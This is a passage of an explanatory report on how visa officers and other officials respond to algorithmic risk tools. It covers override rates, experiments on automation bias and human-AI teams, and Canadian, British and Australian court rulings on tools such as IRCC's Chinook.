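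A trial like this can show whether a tool changes a judge's decisions or she would have made the same ones without it. Suppose her decisions match the tool's recommendation in 80% of the cases where she sees it. If they also match in 80% of the cases where she doesn't, the tool probably isn't changing much. The override rate alone can't show this, because it would be 20% whether or not the tool influenced her.

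A small average effect can also hide larger effects on particular groups. The researchers found signs that the tool made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men whom it rated as risky.

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) returned to the trial and found that the tool's recommendations did not make the judge's decisions to require cash bail more accurate. They also found that replacing the judge with the tool or a large language model would have made the classifications worse. This is good evidence for keeping the judge, but it gives the county little reason to keep the tool. The findings come from one county, and those about a judge in bail hearings may not apply to an officer who spends three minutes on a visa file.

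### Why officials depart from some tools and not others

The most important difference between agencies seems to be how much information officials have that the tool did not use. An Allegheny hotline worker has the caller's account as well as the score. In Spain and Catalonia, officials enter much of what they know before the software calculates the rating, which leaves them less reason to change it afterwards. An agency could raise its override rate by removing officials' judgements from the inputs, but the ratings might get worse.

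Time also matters, but having more of it doesn't simply lead to more overrides. Polish clerks accepted results because they had no time to reconsider them. Kentucky judges often set bail by telephone within minutes, yet they departed from recommendations. An official in a hurry can follow the tool or her own habits, whichever is easier, but she needs time to look for evidence that either is wrong.

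How risky it is for an official to disagree with a tool depends on which mistakes people will notice. The public may blame a Kentucky judge if she releases someone who then commits a violent crime, but nobody will know if she detains someone who would have behaved well. She therefore has much more reason to override a recommendation to release than one to detain. In Poland, by contrast, clerks worried about having to defend any change, so accepting the tool's result was safer.

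A visa officer could face pressure to refuse or to approve. An overstay is usually a more visible mistake than a wrongful refusal, which favours refusal, but the interviews and litigation that Satzewich described favour approval.

These explanations are tentative. Judges have legal independence that job-centre clerks lack, and the studies measure different things, such as changed ratings and racial gaps. Nobody has randomly varied the information, time and incentives of officers using the same visa tool in a real agency. Experiments on simulated decisions can vary those conditions more easily, but less is at stake in them.

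### What is missing for visa officers

Very little published data shows how often visa officers depart from a tool's output, and most of it is old. Bolt's figures for Britain's colour ratings date from 2017. The colours weren't formal recommendations, so granting a visa to a Red applicant was only loosely an override.

IRCC's best-known figure is the 99% to 99.5% agreement in its blind check of automated approvals. Officers in that check didn't know about the automated approval, so the figure doesn't measure how often officers who do know about one overturn it.

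Canada's strong bar on automated refusal also makes it impossible to calculate a conventional override rate for refusals. If software never recommends refusing anyone, an officer who approves or refuses a Tier 3 applicant is neither rejecting nor accepting a recommendation. IRCC could truthfully report that officers never followed a software recommendation to refuse, even if the sorting had affected thousands of their decisions.

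Both governments could release more useful figures without revealing the rules that sort or flag applicants.

| Agency | What it could release | What it would help to show |
|---|---|---|
| IRCC | How many automated eligibility approvals officers overturned, and why | Whether officers reconsider approvals or just complete the remaining checks |
| IRCC | Approval rates by tier, office and month since January 2020 | Whether offices treat similarly sorted applicants differently |
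| IRCC | How often officers refused people whose files the fraud-pattern tool selected but whose documents proved genuine | Whether a cleared suspicion still affects the decision |
| Home Office | Accepted and rejected IPIC recommendations, by type of action, and later changes | Whether caseworkers reject some kinds of advice much less often |
| Home Office | Asylum decisions in which officers found an error in an AI summary | A minimum for how often summaries contain errors |

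Martínez Garay reports that the Catalan government has gone further and published anonymised data on individual prisoners, including a spreadsheet covering 3,814 people released in 2015, whom researchers followed for about four and a half years. To publish similar data, IRCC would have to remove some details or give totals for small groups, because visa files contain information that could identify people. The Home Office's concern that applicants could exploit a tool's details is a good reason to keep the tool's rules secret, but not to withhold the number of times officers disagreed with it.

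None of these figures would show how many refusals were wrong, which only a blind second review could estimate. Suppose IRCC gave other officers a random sample of 1,000 refused visitor visa applications, and they would have approved 80. The estimated disagreement rate would be 8%, plus or minus about 1.7 percentage points. If each review cost $50, the exercise would cost $50,000. If the 8% rate held across the roughly 717,000 refusals in 2018, another officer would have approved about 57,000 of them.

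## What do experiments show about catching wrong advice?

Field data rarely show whether an official was right to depart from a tool's advice. Experimenters can find out by giving many people the same case with either no advice, advice they know is right, or advice they know is wrong. If they assign participants to these groups at random, any consistent difference between the groups' decisions comes from the advice.

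In a hypothetical example, 300 officers read the file of the retired teacher from Nairobi, whose evidence is good enough that refusing her would be a mistake. Of the 100 who see only the file, 30 refuse her. Of the 100 who also see a low-risk rating, 20 refuse her, and of the 100 who also see a high-risk rating, 45 do. The low-risk rating therefore prevents 10 wrongful refusals and the high-risk rating causes 15. In a real office, managers would see only that most officers disagreed with the high-risk rating.

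### Do people trust software more than a human expert?

Some experimenters add a group that gets the same advice from a person, so they can tell a special trust in machines from an ordinary willingness to take advice.

In an experiment in the Netherlands, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc gave participants a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Some participants believed the prediction came from an algorithm, and others believed it came from a human expert. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias in this experiment or in a second one. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, nevertheless cite this work as a demonstration of automation bias.

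The null result means only that participants didn't defer to an algorithm more than to an expert. They may have deferred too much to both. If 40% of each group had followed the mistaken prediction, the comparison would still have shown no automation bias. An applicant who loses her visa because an officer believed a wrong score is harmed just as much if the officer would also have believed a colleague.

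The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants showed selective adherence: they were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person. A third experiment, with Dutch civil servants, again found no automation bias, but selective adherence didn't reappear. The childcare benefits scandal may explain the difference, in which case officers in a country without such a scandal might behave more like the earlier participants. But the participants were also different, so professional experience could also explain it.

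### Can a score cause refusals without recommending them?

*Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2021) reports experiments with 2,140 members of the American public, recruited online. About half assessed defendants awaiting trial, and the rest assessed people seeking a government loan to improve their home. The experiments used a tool that would comply with a strong bar on automated refusal, because it gave a percentage risk and never suggested a decision.

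The researchers tested whether a score changes only what people believe about risk, or also how much risk they will accept. They asked some participants to estimate each applicant's risk and others to make the decision, with or without the score. They used the average estimate for each applicant to measure perceived risk, then checked how often the deciders rejected applicants at that level. If the score affected only beliefs, deciders should have rejected applicants with the same perceived risk equally often whether or not they saw the score.

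The real outcomes were known, because the cases came from records of people who had received loans or been released before trial.

| Outcome | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Loans: average estimated risk of default | 38.5% | 24.3% |
| Loans: applicants rejected | 22.1% | 23.1% |
| Loans: applicants rejected who in fact repaid | 17.3% | 18.5% |
| Bail: average estimated risk | 40.6% | 38.9% |
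| Bail: defendants detained | 44.5% | 42.1% |

In the loan decisions, people who had the score saw applicants as much safer and estimated their risk more accurately, but rejected about as many as they did without it. At a perceived risk of 30%, an applicant's chance of rejection rose from 8.7% without the score to 18.8% with it. In a simulation, better estimates alone would have cut rejections from 22.2% to 14.9%, but the extra caution that came with the score raised them to 23.2%.

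In the bail cases, the score made participants more sensitive to differences in risk, so they released more of the people they thought safe and detained more of those they thought dangerous. Total detention fell, but more for white defendants than for Black defendants. In the study's simulation, the change in how participants weighed risk widened the racial gap in detention from 5.6 to 7.5 percentage points.

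Participants didn't seem to notice any of this. Those who had seen the score expressed less support for basing decisions on risk, although they had just given risk more weight. An officer shown a similar score for visa applicants could become stricter without meaning to, and applicants would then need stronger evidence to satisfy her even though the immigration rules hadn't changed.

There are two reasons for caution about these figures. The researchers inferred each decider's beliefs from other people's estimates, because asking the deciders about risk would have drawn their attention to it. The score also had different effects in the two settings, and the researchers don't know why, so nobody can predict from this experiment whether a visa score would raise or lower refusals.

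Green and Chen describe an experiment in which 340 serving judges sentenced defendants in simulated cases. Seeing a risk assessment made the judges more likely to imprison a poor defendant and less likely to imprison a well-off one. The paper also reviews earlier work, including Green and Chen's *Disparate Interactions*, in which members of the public showed racial bias in responding to risk scores.

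### Professionals who knew the AI discriminated

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre, its in-house science service, tested professionals with an AI that actually discriminated. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe the experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They first asked 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to add up numbers against the clock and to play a game that tested whether they would return money entrusted to them. The researchers then asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals to choose which of these people to hire or lend to. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and earned more if the chosen person did well.

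The researchers randomly gave professionals no AI, a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or a "generic" one that used both and favoured men and Germans. They told participants which kind they had, and told those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The warning didn't make the participants who received it more sceptical, since they followed the generic AI as often as others followed the fair one. Neither group followed the advice much, and the EU Policy Lab (2024), the part of the research centre that ran the project, wrote that overseers "largely ignored AI advice". Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always accepting the advice.

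Yet the generic AI changed who got chosen. Professionals working alone slightly favoured women. With the fair AI that preference disappeared, and with the generic AI they favoured men. A slight influence on each decision can reverse a nearly even outcome without any individual appearing to obey the software. For example, if people working alone pick the woman in 52 of 100 mixed pairs, and the advice switches five of those choices to the man, women are chosen in only 47.

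The professionals' own preferences for men or women, or for Italians or Germans, also continued to affect their choices, about as much with either AI as with none. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that people followed the generic AI more often when its preferences matched their own. This could be selective adherence, but a simpler possibility is that the effects of the two preferences add together. Suppose that a banker's preference for men raises a male applicant's chance of being chosen by five percentage points, and the AI's advice raises it by another five. He does best when both favour him, even if the banker always gives the advice the same weight. Training that reduced the banker's prejudice would then leave the effect of the AI's advice unchanged.

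In follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals, participants put their company's interests above their own view of fairness, and asked for better guidance on when to override. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination. That conclusion is reasonable for this kind of oversight, because the participants had a clear warning, no quota and a financial reason to choose well.

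### Is a person with AI better than either alone?

A rule that sends every refusal to an officer assumes, among other things, that the officer improves the decision. The largest test of that assumption is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis that pooled 370 results from 106 experiments measuring people alone, AI alone and the two together.

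Differences are given as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. People with AI did better than people alone, with a *g* of 0.64. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would beat about 74% of people without it. But people with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, with a *g* of −0.23. In tasks where people chose between fixed options, such as approving or refusing, that *g* was −0.27.

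Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone repeated the exercise for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find and read the studies. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone (0.53). In the 171 results that also measured the AI by itself, people with AI again did worse than whichever of the two did better alone (−0.35). The two collections of studies hardly overlap, so the pattern doesn't depend on one generation of software.

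Two tasks from one earlier experiment illustrate the averages. In both, the AI was right 73% of the time. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept its answer every time. People classifying photographs of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, so they must have corrected at least 17 of every 27 mistakes it made.

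Vaccaro and colleagues found the same split across all the experiments they reviewed. People and AI together did better than either alone when people were better at the task than the AI (effect size 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54). Their explanation is that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves.

Good software is hard to improve on. As before, *p* is the software's error rate, *c* the share of errors the officer catches and *q* the share of correct outputs she changes. In a yes-or-no decision, her review changes accuracy by

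*p* × *c* − (1 − *p*) × *q*

With the hotel reviews, *p* is 27%, so a reviewer breaks even if she is 2.7 times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one. If software is wrong 1% of the time, she has to be 99 times as likely. An officer who mistakenly changed 1% of the correct outputs would then need to catch 99% of the errors.

That calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. In the earlier example, a wrongful refusal cost $10,000 and a wrongful grant cost $2,000. Suppose software refused 10,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and an officer then reversed 20 of the wrongful refusals but also granted visas to 99 people who didn't qualify. Wrong decisions would rise from 100 to 179, but their total cost would fall slightly, from $1,000,000 to $998,000, not counting the officer's pay. A human check on refusals can therefore reduce harm while also reducing accuracy, an effect the meta-analyses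 don't measure.

The comparison with AI alone also matters less to an agency that has already ruled out automated refusal. It is choosing between officers with a tool and officers without one, and on average people in the experiments did better with the tool. Vaccaro and colleagues say that comparing people with and without AI is useful where legal or ethical reasons prevent full automation. The results do weaken one common defence of the ban on automated refusal, that a person will naturally make the software's output more accurate.

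No one knows whether visa officers are more like the people judging hotel reviews or the people classifying birds. Green, a critic of policies that rely on human oversight, cites evidence that algorithms often predict more accurately than public servants. That could be true of predicting overstays, where software can compare thousands of past travellers, but an officer may be better at understanding an odd letter from an employer.

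The 2026 results also offer some support for dividing work between people and AI. Compared with the stronger of the two alone, they did better together when they handled different parts of a task. Canada divides the work this way when software assesses eligibility in easy cases and an officer checks admissibility. However, Vaccaro and colleagues describe these comparisons between kinds of experiment as exploratory, since experiments that divide the work may differ from the rest in other ways.

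### Do explanations help people catch errors?

Agencies often promise that a tool will explain its output so that officers can tell when the output is wrong. In the 2024 meta-analysis, neither explanations nor statements of the AI's confidence made a significant difference to performance. In the 2026 update, people gained more from AI when its output came with an explanation.

Even if the newer result holds up, people can gain more from a tool while catching fewer of its mistakes. For example, a tool might be right in 90% of yes-or-no cases. If officers see no explanation and accept 80% of its advice, whether it is right or wrong, they decide correctly 74% of the time. If a persuasive explanation raises acceptance to 90% for good and bad advice alike, they decide correctly 82% of the time. But they then catch only 10% of the tool's errors, down from 20%, so the explanation doesn't help the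 applicants the tool gets wrong.

*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study in which people were more willing to accept advice that came with an explanation but were no more accurate. In another study, some kinds of explanation made joint human-AI decisions less accurate.

The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment saw an unusually clear explanation of the AI's advice, with a plus or minus sign beside each characteristic. Those with the generic AI could see when it marked an applicant down for being a woman, but they still followed it as often as others followed the fair AI. Because everyone who had an AI saw these signs, the experiment can't show how people would have behaved without them.

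Daish and colleagues tried explaining the AI's bias instead of its reasoning. They asked 48 members of the public to decide simulated parole cases alone, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. Participants showed less ethnic and sex bias with the chart than when they decided alone, but fairness improved only marginally compared with recommendations without the chart.

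The bias figures in those charts were randomly generated, and the researchers had deliberately balanced the recommendations, so the charts couldn't have helped anyone work out which advice was biased. More likely, they reminded people to think about bias when deciding. A reminder is easy to provide and may be worth having, but an officer needs other help to discover that a summary has left out the teacher's house.

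### Which errors do people catch?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that automation bias persists with new AI tools, including in medical diagnosis. This seems to conflict with the Dutch experiments, which found none, and with the Joint Research Centre's professionals, who mostly decided for themselves. But the report also says the size of the effect appears to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. A single average therefore doesn't show how often an officer will catch a mistake.

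Expertise is part of the reason. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, to identify a military target. The cadets then received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. In easy cases, 8.3% of the cadets followed wrong advice, compared with 18.2% of the public.

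Training is a plausible explanation, since cadets learn about AI and about decisions in combat. Selection could also explain the result, because West Point chooses its students and fewer than half of the cadets the researchers invited completed the survey. Even in these easy cases, about one cadet in twelve accepted the wrong answer.

The plausibility of an error probably matters at least as much. Kahn and colleagues observe that today's AI often produces false but believable outputs. In Kémy Adé's case, an officer apparently missed the error in a description that said an immunology researcher built robot panels. An exaggerated description of her laboratory duties would have been far harder to notice.

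Any measured catch rate therefore depends on the mix of errors. If half of a tool's mistakes are absurd and officers catch 90% of those, but only 10% of the believable ones, they catch half overall. Suppose the supplier then fixes every absurd mistake. The tool now makes half as many mistakes and the officers are as careful as before, but their catch rate drops to 10%. An agency that kept relying on the old figure would greatly overestimate how many mistakes its officers catch.

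Reviewers' responses also depend on whether the advice is favorable or unfavorable. Loan applicants gained little from reassuring scores, and the Dutch participants were more willing to accept negative advice about a minority teacher. A visa officer may similarly catch a mistaken low-risk rating for someone from a country she distrusts but miss a mistaken high-risk rating for the same person. Her average catch rate could look respectable even if most of the errors she missed hurt people from countries she distrusts.

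### From a short online task to a visa office

Experimenters have to include wrong advice often enough to measure how people respond to it. If a tool were wrong in 1% of cases, about three-quarters of people making 30 decisions would never see an error. Officers may work for days without seeing one, which probably makes them less vigilant. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. In this respect, experiments probably overstate how well officers catch mistakes.

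Researchers also discard careless participants. Green and Chen recruited 2,685 people but analysed only the 2,140 who finished and passed tests of comprehension and attention. This is good research practice, but an agency can't discard the refusals an officer issued while tired.

Time pressure is harder to compare. Participants in the same experiment spent an average of 19 minutes on the whole exercise, or less than 40 seconds on each of 30 decisions. Canadian visa officers reportedly spend two or three minutes on each decision. But participants read a profile of only seven facts, while an officer may have to read bank statements, letters and a travel history, with another file waiting.

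Experience could help officers. The 2026 meta-analysis provides some evidence for this, since people recruited through online task sites gained less from AI than other participants did. Green and Chen accept that their participants weren't experts, but they note that judges and financial professionals show many of the same biases as everyone else, and they cite a study in which experts made worse use of algorithmic forecasts than the public did. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the discriminatory AI influenced professionals even though nearly half of them had more than five years' experience.

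Officials may also learn through practice to use a tool in ways that a short experiment wouldn't reveal. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied transcripts of real caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores and paid attention to extreme ones. An experiment that estimated one average effect across all scores would understate the influence of extreme scores and overstate that of mid-range ones.

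These experiments are unfair to officials in one important respect, which is that they take away the advantage of having information the software lacks. Gaudeul and colleagues deliberately limited their AI to facts that the professionals could also see, and the loan applicants' profiles in the American experiment contained the same facts as the software used. This makes the comparison clean, but the hotline workers in Allegheny County had that advantage. A visa officer who reads the daughter's letter or telephones an employer has a similar one, if she has time to do it.

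Finally, experimenters usually choose cases with a known answer, such as whether a borrower repaid. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that the true, unbiased outcome of many real decisions is difficult or impossible to identify, which makes automation bias difficult to prove. The teacher's file was an easy case because it left no reasonable ground for refusal, but careful officers could disagree about the files of many refused applicants. An experiment with those files could measure how many decisions a risk rating changes, but not how many of the changes were mistakes.

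## When do courts find that an officer did not really decide?

A judge reviewing a visa refusal works from the application, the officer's notes and the refusal letter. In Canada, the judge presumes that the officer considered all the evidence unless the applicant shows otherwise. Several applicants have argued in Federal Court that Chinook, IRCC's spreadsheet tool for processing applications, had in effect made the decision or limited the officer's discretion. They lost that argument in the best-known cases, but some won anyway because the officer's reasons ignored their evidence.

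### Three legal arguments

The most direct argument against a decision is that the wrong person made it. When a law gives someone a power, that person must exercise it, although courts apply the rule flexibly. In *Carltona*, a 1943 case about a requisitioned factory, the English Court of Appeal accepted that civil servants may decide in a minister's name, because no minister could handle every case personally. But in *Lavender* (1970), an English judge overturned a housing minister's refusal to let a company dig gravel on farmland. The minister's policy was to refuse unless the agriculture minister dropped his objection, so in effect the agriculture minister had decided. An officer who refused every applicant that a tool failed to clear would be in a similar position.

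An officer who decides personally can still fetter her discretion by letting a policy or a tool bind her. The leading case is *British Oxygen*, which the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided in 1970. The company had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders costing about £20 each. The Board of Trade refused it a grant because the Board's policy excluded items that cost less than £25. The Lords ruled against the company, holding that an agency may follow a policy as firm as a rule, provided it will listen to anyone with something new to say. An officer can therefore follow a tool's recommendations 99% of the time without fettering her discretion, if she would have departed from them for a good enough reason.

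Fettering claims sometimes succeed. Khan (2026), in *Court grants judicial review of rejected LMIA applications*, reports that the Federal Court found an officer had fettered their discretion and failed to address relevant documents when refusing a company's applications to hire foreign workers. Khan does not mention any software.

The third argument is that the official's reasons are seriously flawed. In *Vavilov* (2019), the Supreme Court of Canada told judges to start with the explanation the official gave, which must be coherent and fit the facts and the law. The applicant has to show a serious flaw, and the judge generally won't weigh the evidence again. Later explanations, including sworn statements, generally can't justify a decision, according to *Back to Reasons First*, a commentary by the law firm McCarthy Tétrault on a 2026 appeal ruling.

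The three arguments require very different evidence.

| Argument | What the retired teacher from Nairobi would have to show | Where the proof would be |
|---|---|---|
| The officer didn't decide | Software chose the outcome and the officer only put her name to it | System logs and records of time spent on the file |
| The officer fettered her discretion | She treated a score, flag or tier as settling the case, whatever the evidence | Instructions, the officer's testimony, patterns across many cases |
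| The reasons don't justify the refusal | They ignore or contradict important evidence, such as the teacher's house and husband in Kenya | The application and the officer's notes |

The teacher can make the third argument without knowing anything about the agency's software. The first is especially difficult in Canada because section 186.1 of the immigration act allows automated systems to make decisions, so even proof that software had refused her might not be enough to win.

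### The Chinook cases

In *Haghshenas*, the Federal Court (2023) heard a challenge from an Iranian entrepreneur who had been refused a work permit to start an elevator business. The officer's detailed notes criticised his plan for projecting more than $540,000 in first-year profits without evidence of any clients, and for budgeting for an office but not a warehouse. He argued that the refusal was based on artificial intelligence in the form of Chinook.

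Justice Henry Brown agreed that AI had assembled some of the input, but found that a visa officer had made the decision. IRCC says Chinook contains no AI. Brown held that whether a refusal was reasonable doesn't depend on whether AI was used, and that ruling otherwise "would elevate process over substance". That was sensible in this case, because the notes showed that a person had engaged with the applicant's plan, but it goes too far as a general principle. Judges overturn well-reasoned decisions when the official was biased, so the process must sometimes matter.

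Two months later, in *Raja*, the Federal Court (2023) considered a restaurant owner's claim that Chinook let officers handle applications too quickly to assess them properly. Justice Shirzad Ahmed dismissed the case because the owner had no evidence linking the tool to any unfairness in his own application. The officer had wrongly written that the owner wasn't a director of his Canadian company, although its articles listed him as one. The judge considered this mistake minor because the officer could still reasonably doubt how much of the company the owner held. Either hurried reading or an ordinary lapse could well have caused the mistake.

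Applicants did better when they challenged the officer's reasons. In *Safarian*, the Federal Court (2023) reviewed the refusal of an Iranian engineer who wanted to take an MBA. The officer's notes were mostly stock statements that appeared to come from Chinook. Justice Sébastien Grammond accepted that officers may use stock text, as long as the court can tell that they considered the facts of the case. This officer had doubted the engineer's plans partly because his employer's letter promised him a promotion without mentioning a raise. The judge called the reasons "devoid of logic" and overturned the refusal.

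At the hearing, the government's lawyer offered a better reason. The duties in the employer's letter nearly matched the engineer's current duties, so perhaps the degree wouldn't advance his career. Grammond refused to rely on this because the officer hadn't mentioned it. *Federal Court remits case* (Carolino, 2026) reports a similar ruling about a student from Nepal. This rule helps applicants when a tool has supplied thin reasons, because the government's lawyer can't replace them with better ones in court.

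Five days after *Safarian*, Grammond overturned another refusal in *Khosravi*. Kimia Khosravi had left engineering to work in tourism and planned to build a resort hotel on family land in northern Iran, so she applied to study hotel management in Canada. The officer replied with three stock sentences, one of which called the course redundant. According to the Federal Court (2023), the officer seemed to have picked out a few facts and generated reasons "by ticking boxes". Grammond didn't know whether Chinook had caused the problem, but he warned that a decision may well be unreasonable if a tool gives the officer a "truncated vision" of the application.

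That warning could apply even more strongly to AI summaries. If a summary omitted the teacher's house and the officer then refused her for having no property, she could win by pointing to the deeds in her application, without having to prove that the summary caused the mistake.

### Mehrara and the missing spreadsheets

The most thorough challenge to Chinook came in *Mehrara*, which the Federal Court (2024) decided that October. Fatemah Mehrara, an Iranian with a background in chemical engineering, wanted to study management before starting a new production business. The officer thought her ties to Iran were weak because her child would travel with her, even though her husband would stay behind. The officer also saw no logical progression in her studies. Justice Michael Battista overturned the refusal because the officer hadn't explained why leaving her husband in Iran gave her so little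 reason to return, or why her detailed study plan was unconvincing.

Her lawyers had also argued that Chinook fettered the officer's discretion. They said the officer hadn't produced the tool's training materials and had given a sworn statement that resembled another officer's. They also estimated that the officer could have spent little time on the file. Battista called the argument speculative. He reasoned that a government lawyer might have suggested the similar wording and that the time estimate rested on untested assumptions that the government disputed.

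The lawyers then asked the judge to stop presuming, in any Chinook case, that the officer had considered all the evidence. He refused, because without the presumption officers would have to discuss every document. But he added that the presumption shouldn't be hard to overcome when the reasons omit something important, and Mehrara had just overcome it on that basis.

A harder question was whether IRCC should have given the court the material that Chinook generated. Officers' working notes disappear when the spreadsheets are deleted each day. Battista held that such notes are only marginally relevant, if at all, because a judge reviews the final reasons and not the thoughts that preceded them. That reasoning suits a complaint about the reasons much better than a complaint of fettering, which depends on what the officer was thinking. A note such as "high risk, refuse" could be an applicant's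 best evidence of fettering.

The argument about risk indicators, which warn officers about trends the department has detected, came closer to succeeding. IRCC can adopt indicators that its fraud-pattern tool has identified, and Battista accepted that problematic indicators could raise concerns about bias. But the evidence described a safeguard between the tool's findings and the indicators in Chinook. In any case, Mehrara's file recorded no risk indicators, and the officer testified that she didn't know what they were.

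Battista therefore found no fettering and no gap in the record, but he wrote that the daily deletion "may not reflect best practice", particularly where risk indicators are present. In an earlier case, *Ocran*, the court had left open whether the missing spreadsheets made the record deficient, according to CILA's *Federal Court of Canada Jurisprudence on the Use of Assisted Decision-Making Tools*. Mehrara's lawyers hadn't filed the usual request for documents, because they believed nothing was left to produce.

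*Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a legal commentary from Administrative Law Matters, interprets the ruling to mean that the government need not explain how officers used technology unless the reasons for a decision show some sign that the technology affected it improperly. The commentary concludes that people who want to know about government software should rely on access-to-information requests and new legislation instead of court cases.

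### Rulings since Mehrara

The court has kept to this position. Mondaq's *How to Challenge a Legal Decision Made With AI* describes a woman who argued that an officer must have relied on software because the refusals for her and her relatives were so similar. The judge replied that different reasons would have been more troubling, since the family had submitted the same documents. In *Pjetracaj*, a 2025 case about a visitor visa, the court required "clear evidence" that Chinook had made a decision unfair or unreasonable, and there was no evidence that the officer had used it.

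In *Juárez Lopez* (Federal Court, 2025), the evidence was more concrete, because the officer's reasons and the statement that Chinook had been used carried the same time stamp. Ana Karen Juárez Lopez, who wanted to study personal fitness training, challenged the officer's use of Chinook. Justice Grammond held that the time stamp didn't show how long the officer had spent reviewing the application. He is right, because it may record only when the officer saved her work. A log of when the officer opened each document would be better evidence, though it couldn't show how carefully she read them.

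Juárez Lopez lost and Khosravi won, although Justice Grammond heard both cases, both women were changing careers, and both refusals involved Chinook. The main difference was that Khosravi's application explained her hotel project in detail, whereas Grammond found Juárez Lopez's reasons for studying "extremely vague". A short refusal can be an adequate response to a vague application but not to a detailed one. This is fair up to a point, but it favours applicants who know what to write or can pay someone who does.

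*Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* (Karas and Asadi, 2026) describes the court's approach as cautious and conventional. Under that approach, an officer who overlooks central evidence has made an error whether or not they used a tool, and using a tool is not an error in itself. The ruling on the nonexistent quotation in a Hungarian refugee's case followed the same logic, since the judge overturned the decision without establishing where the quotation came from.

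A court victory also does not guarantee a permit. Khosravi, Safarian and Mehrara each won only a new decision by a different officer. Andrew Koltun, an Ontario immigration lawyer, told The Canadian Press that an Afghan client of his won in court, but the second decision copied the first one's reasons and repeated the same error (Global News, 2026). The client had to sue again and had waited more than a year and a half without getting a hearing date.

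### Australia's computer-generated letter

In *Pintarich* (2018), an Australian court considered whether a computer-generated letter was a decision. A tax officer had entered information into a template, and the computer produced a letter offering Mr Pintarich a way to settle his tax debt. The letter indicated that if he paid about A$839,000 by a certain date, that sum would include the interest. He paid, but the tax office later told him that the letter was a mistake and that he still owed interest.

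The Full Federal Court sided with the tax office by two judges to one. The majority held that a decision normally requires an official to reach a conclusion through a mental process and then express it. Nobody had concluded that Pintarich should be excused the interest, so there was no decision for him to enforce. Justice Duncan Kerr, dissenting, thought the law had to recognise that technology had changed how agencies decide, and he worried about letting them disown what they had told people through their systems.

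The majority's test helped the agency here and hurt the person who had trusted the letter, but it could help a refused applicant. If no official had reached a conclusion about her application, she could argue that the agency still had to decide it. She would have to prove that nobody had thought about it, however, and an officer who glanced at a screen and clicked "refuse" has probably thought enough to satisfy the test. Australia's Migration Act also avoids the problem for many visas by treating the output of an authorised computer program as the minister's own decision.

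In Britain, people can also challenge the system instead of a single decision. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that police in south Wales had breached their equality duty when using live facial recognition, because they hadn't done enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The force relied on the fact that officers checked each match before approaching anyone. The court held that this didn't remedy the breach, because people also make mistakes in identifying faces. A challenger using this argument doesn't have to show that bias affected her own case. The campaigners who challenged Britain's visa streaming tool also relied on equality law, but the Home Office withdrew the tool before a court could rule.

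### What can a refused applicant find out?

Applicants to Canada's immigration department (IRCC) rarely learn how it sorted their files. Yameena Ansari, an immigration lawyer, told New Canadian Media, in an article republished by the Prince Albert Daily Herald, that applicants have no formal way to challenge a triage classification, and that the records they can obtain contain no simple note of whether automated triage played a role. Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed, who represented Mehrara, said she had seen risk-indicator language in officers' notes only a handful of times in thousands of cases. Officers may rarely see such warnings or may seldom write them down.

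Karas (2026) notes in *AI and accountability* that, as a result, applicants have to show how technology affected a decision but often can't get the information they need to do so. IRCC points out that it gives refused applicants written reasons and publishes impact assessments of its tools. The reasons help with a *Vavilov* argument, but the impact assessments describe a system in general terms and don't show what happened to the teacher's file.

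*Is This Not Enough?*, the University of Toronto study, shows how little applicants get from them. In the assessment of visitor visa triage, only nine of the 65 risk questions ask for a long written explanation. The researchers also collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit communities about Canadian immigration. Three of the 42 topics they identified concerned visitor visas directly, and these made up about 5% of the posts, or roughly 160. People asked why they had been refused, how long they would wait, when to apply, and whether an American visa would help. They also compared bank balances.

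One person described a friend who was refused a Canadian transit visa on the ground that his assets were insufficient for the trip. The friend had a layover of about four hours and had declared C$1,500 for the stay. If that account is complete, he could plausibly argue under *Vavilov* that the refusal was unreasonable, since the reason given makes little sense. But he cannot tell whether a person misread his application or a tool displayed it badly.

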